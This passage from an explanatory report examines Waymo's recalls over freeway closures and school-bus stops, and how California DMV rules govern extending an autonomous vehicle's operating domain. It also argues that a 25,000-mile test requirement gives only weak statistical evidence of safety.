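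Waymo was right to shrink the operating domain quickly in these cases, but it resumed freeway driving only nine days after the software update began. That could have been enough time if the vehicles had faced many closures in tests. The recall report and press accounts include the number of failures but not the number of closures that vehicles handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether the June software was any better.

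A software repair for school buses raises the same doubt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 and that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the repair.

### What operators must report

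California requires approval before an operator extends its domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a revision the state has now adopted, requires a manufacturer applying to amend its permit's operating parameters to submit an updated safety case supported by road tests or simulation. The manufacturer must also drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain, half the minimum for a first permit. For amendments, the minimum is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and 250,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, days and times of operation and the starting date.

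The California DMV can also narrow the operating domain itself by limiting fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Waymo narrowed its domain in 2026 and then reported the changes to NHTSA, the federal regulator, as part of recalls. In the EU, as in California, adding a location requires an amended approval.

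California's mileage requirement provides only weak statistical evidence. If a vehicle drives 25,000 miles without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 8,300 miles. The miles can come from anywhere in the intended domain, so only some of them need to come from the added part. If that part accounts for a tenth of the miles, we can be equally confident only that the failure rate there is below about one in 830 miles. An operator that wants to extend its service into heavier rain should therefore report the miles and failures in heavier rain separately.
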